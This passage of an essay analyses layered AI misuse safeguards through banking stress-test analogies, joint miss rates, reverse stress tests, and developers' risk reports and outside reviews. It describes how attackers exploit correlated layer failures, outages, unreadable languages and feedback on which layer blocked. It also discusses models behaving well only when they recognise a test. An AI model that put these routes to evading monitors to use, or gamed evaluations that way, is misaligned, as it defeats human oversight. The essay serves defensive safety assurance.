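Before the financial crisis, the United States had tied capital requirements to a stress test once. The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that if the companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion.

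*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The regulator had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. This may be because the law required the regulator to publish the whole model, which made changes cumbersome. The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise for ten quarters and then fall by 11%, but they actually fell by 18%.

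Frame and colleagues then reran the test with better inputs. If the regulator had updated the model every quarter and added variables such as credit scores, it would have found a shortage of capital a year earlier. Using the actual fall in house prices as the scenario would have revealed a shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. They don't regard the mild scenario as a flaw in itself, since a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved.

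The test also considered only loans that the companies already held, but loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. A developer makes the same mistake by testing a stack on known attacks and still relying on the result after new ones appear. The remedy is to repeat the whole test on every layer whenever a new class of attack appears. This case shows that a company can keep passing a stress test almost until it fails, though one case can't show how often stress tests fail.

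### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test examines only the scenarios that someone thought to include. A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous outcome and works back to what could cause it. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks had to describe a geopolitical crisis that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. A three-point drop is slightly more than the typical loss in past European banking crises. The banks couldn't assume any new government rescue.

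The banks commonly named wars, sanctions and disrupted supply chains as triggers, and 86 listed cyberattacks among the operational problems they might face. The size of the shock needed to reach the target varied widely. If a bank needs an implausibly large shock, it may be very safe, or its model may underestimate the effect of shocks. The same two explanations are possible when a developer can't think of anything that would defeat a stack.

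In their planned responses, 59% of the banks would suspend or cut payments to shareholders and 40% would sell assets. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but the supervisors warned that such measures may work less well if many banks take them at once.

### One stack, three tests

This example uses invented figures for a stack with a guard model, a probe and an output monitor. In the normal test, the developer sends the same 10,000 attacks to every layer. The guard model misses 500, the probe 1,000 and the monitor 800. 40 attacks get past all three, so the joint miss rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. Multiplying the separate miss rates would give 0.04%.

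For the stressed test, the developer assumes that attackers have completely defeated one layer. The log from the normal test already shows how often the other two miss together. But attacks that defeat the guard model may also be harder for the probe and monitor, so the developer then switches the layer off and has testers attack the remaining two:

| Layer assumed defeated | Other two both miss, from the log | Other two both miss, new attacks |
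|---|---:|---:|
| Guard model | 2.0% | 6% |
| Probe | 1.2% | 2% |
| Output monitor | 1.5% | 4% |

The stack depends most on the guard model. Losing it multiplies the joint miss rate by 5 when estimated from the log, and by 15 once testers adapt to its absence.

A new class of attack then appears, and 45 of 500 examples (9%) get past all three layers. If this class makes up a tenth of attacks, the overall joint miss rate rises from 0.4% to about 1.3%. If attackers switch to it entirely, the rate is 9%.

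The developer also measures how the result changes with effort. Testers get a fixed number of attempts at each harmful request, and the request counts as a success if any attempt gets past the stack:

| Attempts per request | Tester sees only the final response | Tester also learns which layer blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 7% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 70% |

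A plot of these two columns is a far more useful description of the stack than the 0.4% alone. The gap between the columns is a reason to hide which layer blocked a prompt, and the rise within each column is a reason to suspend accounts after a few blocked attempts, although attackers can open several accounts. The developer can also state a limit on the stack's use, for example that it isn't adequate against anyone who can make 100 attempts.

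For the reverse test, the developer supposes that 10% of attacks are getting through and asks how this could have happened. More correlation can't be the whole answer. The guard model misses only 5% of the original attacks, so the joint miss rate on those attacks can't exceed 5%. Something must have at least doubled the guard model's misses and made the other layers miss the same attacks. The developer lists possible causes and measures or estimates the joint miss rate j for the attacks that each one affects. If the other attacks still get through 0.4% of the time, the share that the cause must affect is (10% − 0.4%)/(j − 0.4%):

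| Shared cause | Joint miss rate for affected attacks | Share of attacks it must affect |
|---|---:|---:|
| An outage that lets requests through unchecked | 100% | 9.6% |
| Conversations too long for any layer to read in full | 40% | 24% |
| A blind spot in the base model behind both the guard model and the monitor | 10% | 100% |
| A language that neither the guard model nor the probe can read | 8% | Can't reach 10% |

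The last two rows assume that the remaining layer keeps its normal miss rate. The developer has to test this assumption, because a language that defeats two layers may well be difficult for the third.

The outage is the most urgent problem. If attacks arrived evenly through the year, the outage would have to last about 35 days to let through 10% of them. But attackers who noticed it could send all their attacks while it lasted, so an hour might be enough. The developer can keep outages from letting attacks through by making the system refuse all requests whenever a safeguard is offline, though this would block harmless requests too.

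The other causes need their own remedies. If each remedy sends suspicious cases to the same human reviewers, one large attack campaign could overwhelm them, much as banks would struggle if they all tried to sell assets at once.

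## Do developers and regulators account for safeguards failing together?

Developers partly account for safeguards failing together. They test some of their safeguard stacks by attacking the whole stack, which captures joint failures whatever the cause, and Anthropic gives qualitative ratings of how well some safeguards would work if others had failed. But companies have no common way of reporting this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that they don't make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Bank regulators, by contrast, already tell banks to assess the risk of all their models together.

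### Single layers and whole stacks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal explicitly to defence in depth, as Dung and Mai note. Google DeepMind does so when discussing misuse in its 2025 approach to technical safety, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The test results that these companies and Anthropic have published, described in earlier sections, measure quite different things:

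| Developer | What faced the attacks | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra's trained refusals | The miss rate of one layer |
| Google DeepMind | A probe that sends uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash | The errors of the pair, which isn't a stack because the probe decides clear cases alone |
| Anthropic | A complete system of classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |

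Anthropic's figure comes closest to a joint miss rate, because testers had to defeat the complete system. But Anthropic doesn't report each layer's miss rate on the same attempts, so outsiders can't calculate how dependent the layers are or how much protection would remain if one stopped working. The companies may well have such figures and keep them private.

Anthropic also regularly publishes assessments of catastrophic risk. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 considers models and safeguards together and gives each risk an overall rating in words. The report rates the risk of someone using Anthropic's models to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's more capable models have extra protections against this, called ASL-3, which include real-time classifiers. Anthropic tests these protections through red teaming and bug bounties,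 which pay outsiders for successful attacks.

Anthropic also searches for widely available jailbreaks and fixes the ones it finds. In another document, it says it pays outside vendors to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. These measures are useful because they shorten the time during which other people can use an attack that gets past the classifiers. They don't stop the first such attack, so they aren't further layers of a stack. If 200 people a day would try a published jailbreak, fixing it in two days instead of 30 cuts the number of uses from 6,000 to 400, but the joint miss rate stays the same until the fix. A safety argument that multiplied the classifiers' miss rate by a "miss rate" for the bounty would confuse a shorter period of exposure with a lower chance that an attack gets through.

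Layers that do run at the same time are also easy to overcount. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that its classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning, and that several can run at once, each watching for specific types of harm. Ten such classifiers might provide only one layer against any particular harm. They also share an origin with the model they protect, so the base model is a suspected common cause of failure, though only a test on shared prompts could show how much it matters.

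### An argument made of separate claims

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment, the risk that a model's own behaviour leads to catastrophic harm. The report's most developed reasoning is therefore about misalignment rather than the filters that stop misuse.

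Two of the argument's eight main claims work like conditional miss rates expressed in words. If misalignment is known, or appears only in some contexts, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated". If it is unknown and pervasive, harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic therefore expects its other safeguards to work less well where training has failed most badly. If it had assumed that safeguards fail independently, it would have given both cases the same rating.

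Another claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is itself "very unlikely". It rests on four narrower judgements:

| Evidence | Rating of unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

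The conclusion is stronger than any of the four judgements, which is reasonable only if they draw on separate information. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial chance of a model being misaligned is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each judgement rests on evidence three times as likely if the model is safe. If the four pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the model is misaligned, the odds of misalignment fall by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, to 1 to 324, or a probability of about 0.3%. If all four repeat the same information, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

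Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, could create this kind of overlap. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would look safe in the alignment assessment, and earlier models that did the same would have left a reassuring record. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The document also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which probably adds less than an outside review because a reviewer from the same family of models may share the blind spots of the models being assessed.

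### Layers that were switched off or weakening

Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report. The same report disclosed that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources in one instance, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

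A correlation measured on ordinary traffic can't reveal a gap like this, because the missing layer works normally everywhere else. Even a small gap can account for most of the misses. If the full stack misses 0.4% of attacks, and the layers that remain on the route with the gap miss 10%, the overall miss rate roughly doubles once 4% of attacks take that route, and attackers who knew about it would all take it.

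Safeguards can also weaken together while all of them are running. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. If several monitors read the same agent's written reasoning, anything that makes that reasoning less informative affects them all, even if they come from different companies. AISI's finding identifies a common cause that developers should test for, though it doesn't measure joint failure.

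### What outside reviewers have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment shows that one evaluator can work with competing developers, which would make it easier to collect comparable figures on joint failures.

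In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that these protections are enough in combination, and it may not apply to more capable models. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

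The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't provide a new measurement of how the safeguards fail together. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company also says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Access like METR's makes it possible to check a joint miss rate, but doesn't ensure that anyone will unless the evaluator asks for one or a rule requires it.

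In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize how much regulatory attention goes to trivial tests and to protections built into the models themselves. They want policy to target the whole deployed system. For high-risk uses, they suggest encouraging or requiring external monitoring, diversity, partitioning (keeping parts separate so that faults don't spread) and mechanisms that fail safely.

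Anthropic writes in its February risk report that it will use separate documents where legal requirements differ from what the report covers. Regulators could therefore receive figures on joint failures that public risk reports omit.

### Stating dependence in a safety case

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend extending the descriptions that developers publish with their models into assurance cases for whole systems. They think testing isn't enough, because developers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. For a stack of safeguards, this means developers need to count joint misses and also explain what could make the count rise.

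Bloomfield and Rushby also call for AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Neither property guarantees a low joint miss rate. Yang found that judges from different companies were barely more independent than judges from the same company. Yang also found that making a rule layer more accurate did not make the stack safer. A safety case should therefore state the dependence between layers directly.

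The next table shows what such a statement could contain, using the invented three-layer stack from the stress tests:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The stack lets through less than 1% of attacks by people who try once per request and see only the final response |
| Input population | 10,000 chat attacks in English from six known classes, with the collection date and the share of each class |
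| Coverage | Every route by which users reach the model, and any route that skips a layer |
| Configuration | The version and threshold of each layer, with referrals to a human counted as misses |
| Separate miss rates | Guard model 5%, probe 10%, output monitor 8% |
| Joint estimate | 40 attacks, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Result under independence | 0.04% |
| Suspected common causes | A base model shared by the guard model and monitor; languages that the guard model and probe can't read; conversations too long for any layer |
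| Loss of a layer | With the guard model defeated, 6% of new attacks get past the other two |
| Remeasurement | After any change to a layer or its base model, after a new class of attack appears, and in any case after three months |

The population is listed near the top because every number below depends on it. "Jailbreak attempts" would be too vague, because a reader should be able to tell whether the 0.4% applies to, say, encoded prompts or attacks on an agent with tools. The coverage entry would expose a gap like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, as long as someone compares the entry with the actual traffic.

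The joint estimate should include the raw count and its confidence interval, because the argument has to rest on the upper limit. Here the upper limit of 0.54% leaves some room below the claimed 1%, and the developer can work out how quickly a new class of attack would use it up. If 9% of the new attacks get through, as in the stress test, the claim fails once they make up more than a share s of all attacks, where

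0.54% × (1 − s) + 9% × s = 1%.

Solving this gives s ≈ 5.4%. Developers can then state in the safety case that the claim becomes invalid if the new class exceeds about 5% of attacks.

Reporting the result under independence alongside the joint estimate shows how much multiplying the layers' failure rates would have lowered the estimated probability that all three fail. A developer without joint data could instead use the Fréchet–Hoeffding upper bound, which is 5% for these three layers, but could then no longer claim that this probability is below 1%.

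For each suspected common cause, the statement should include whether the developer has tested it and what the result was. Leaving out an untested cause would make a gap in the testing look like a reassuring result, though an untested cause isn't evidence that the stack is unsafe. If the developer has tested attacks in 20 languages and found only three languages that both the guard model and the probe fail to read, a reviewer can ask how well the output monitor handles those three.

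The three-month deadline is arbitrary, and the other conditions for remeasuring matter more. If a developer replaces the base model behind both the guard model and the monitor, every entry that involves either of them may change, even if each layer's own miss rate stays the same. Retesting the layers one at a time wouldn't detect those changes.

### Reasons for keeping the figures private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything in such a statement. Anthropic explains in its update on evaluators that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. It redacted parts of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for similar reasons. Anthropic made the redacted passages available to its technical employees and an internal team that stress-tests the report, and planned to show them to some outside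 reviewers.

The security objection is strongest for the list of common causes, since an attacker who learns which languages two layers can't read knows which languages to try. It is much weaker for the joint miss rate, because the figure of 0.4% doesn't reveal which attacks succeed, and attackers can roughly estimate it by trying attacks themselves. A developer could publish the claim, a general description of the population, the joint count and the date, and share the attacks and common causes only with evaluators. The commercial objection hardly applies to the published items, because none of them discloses how the company trained its models.

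Private review can leave readers unable to check a reviewer's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research rather than safeguards, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. In the October review, examples missing from the public version of the risk report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

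Confirming very low rates is expensive because it can take tens of thousands of attacks, but attacks are getting cheaper to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

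This was a contest between attackers, so it gives no joint miss rate. But once a developer has the attacks, running each one through every layer and recording the scores should take little extra work. The result would be useful, though it would describe how the stack performs against that automated attacker rather than against all attacks.

A published joint miss rate can go out of date quickly because safeguards change often. The bounties ran between April 20 and September 11, so if the three generations of classifiers followed one another over that period, each lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report only every three to six months, so a joint miss rate in one could easily describe safeguards that are no longer in use. But a two-day test is short enough to repeat for each generation, and a developer could post each result with its date and configuration without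 waiting for the next full report.
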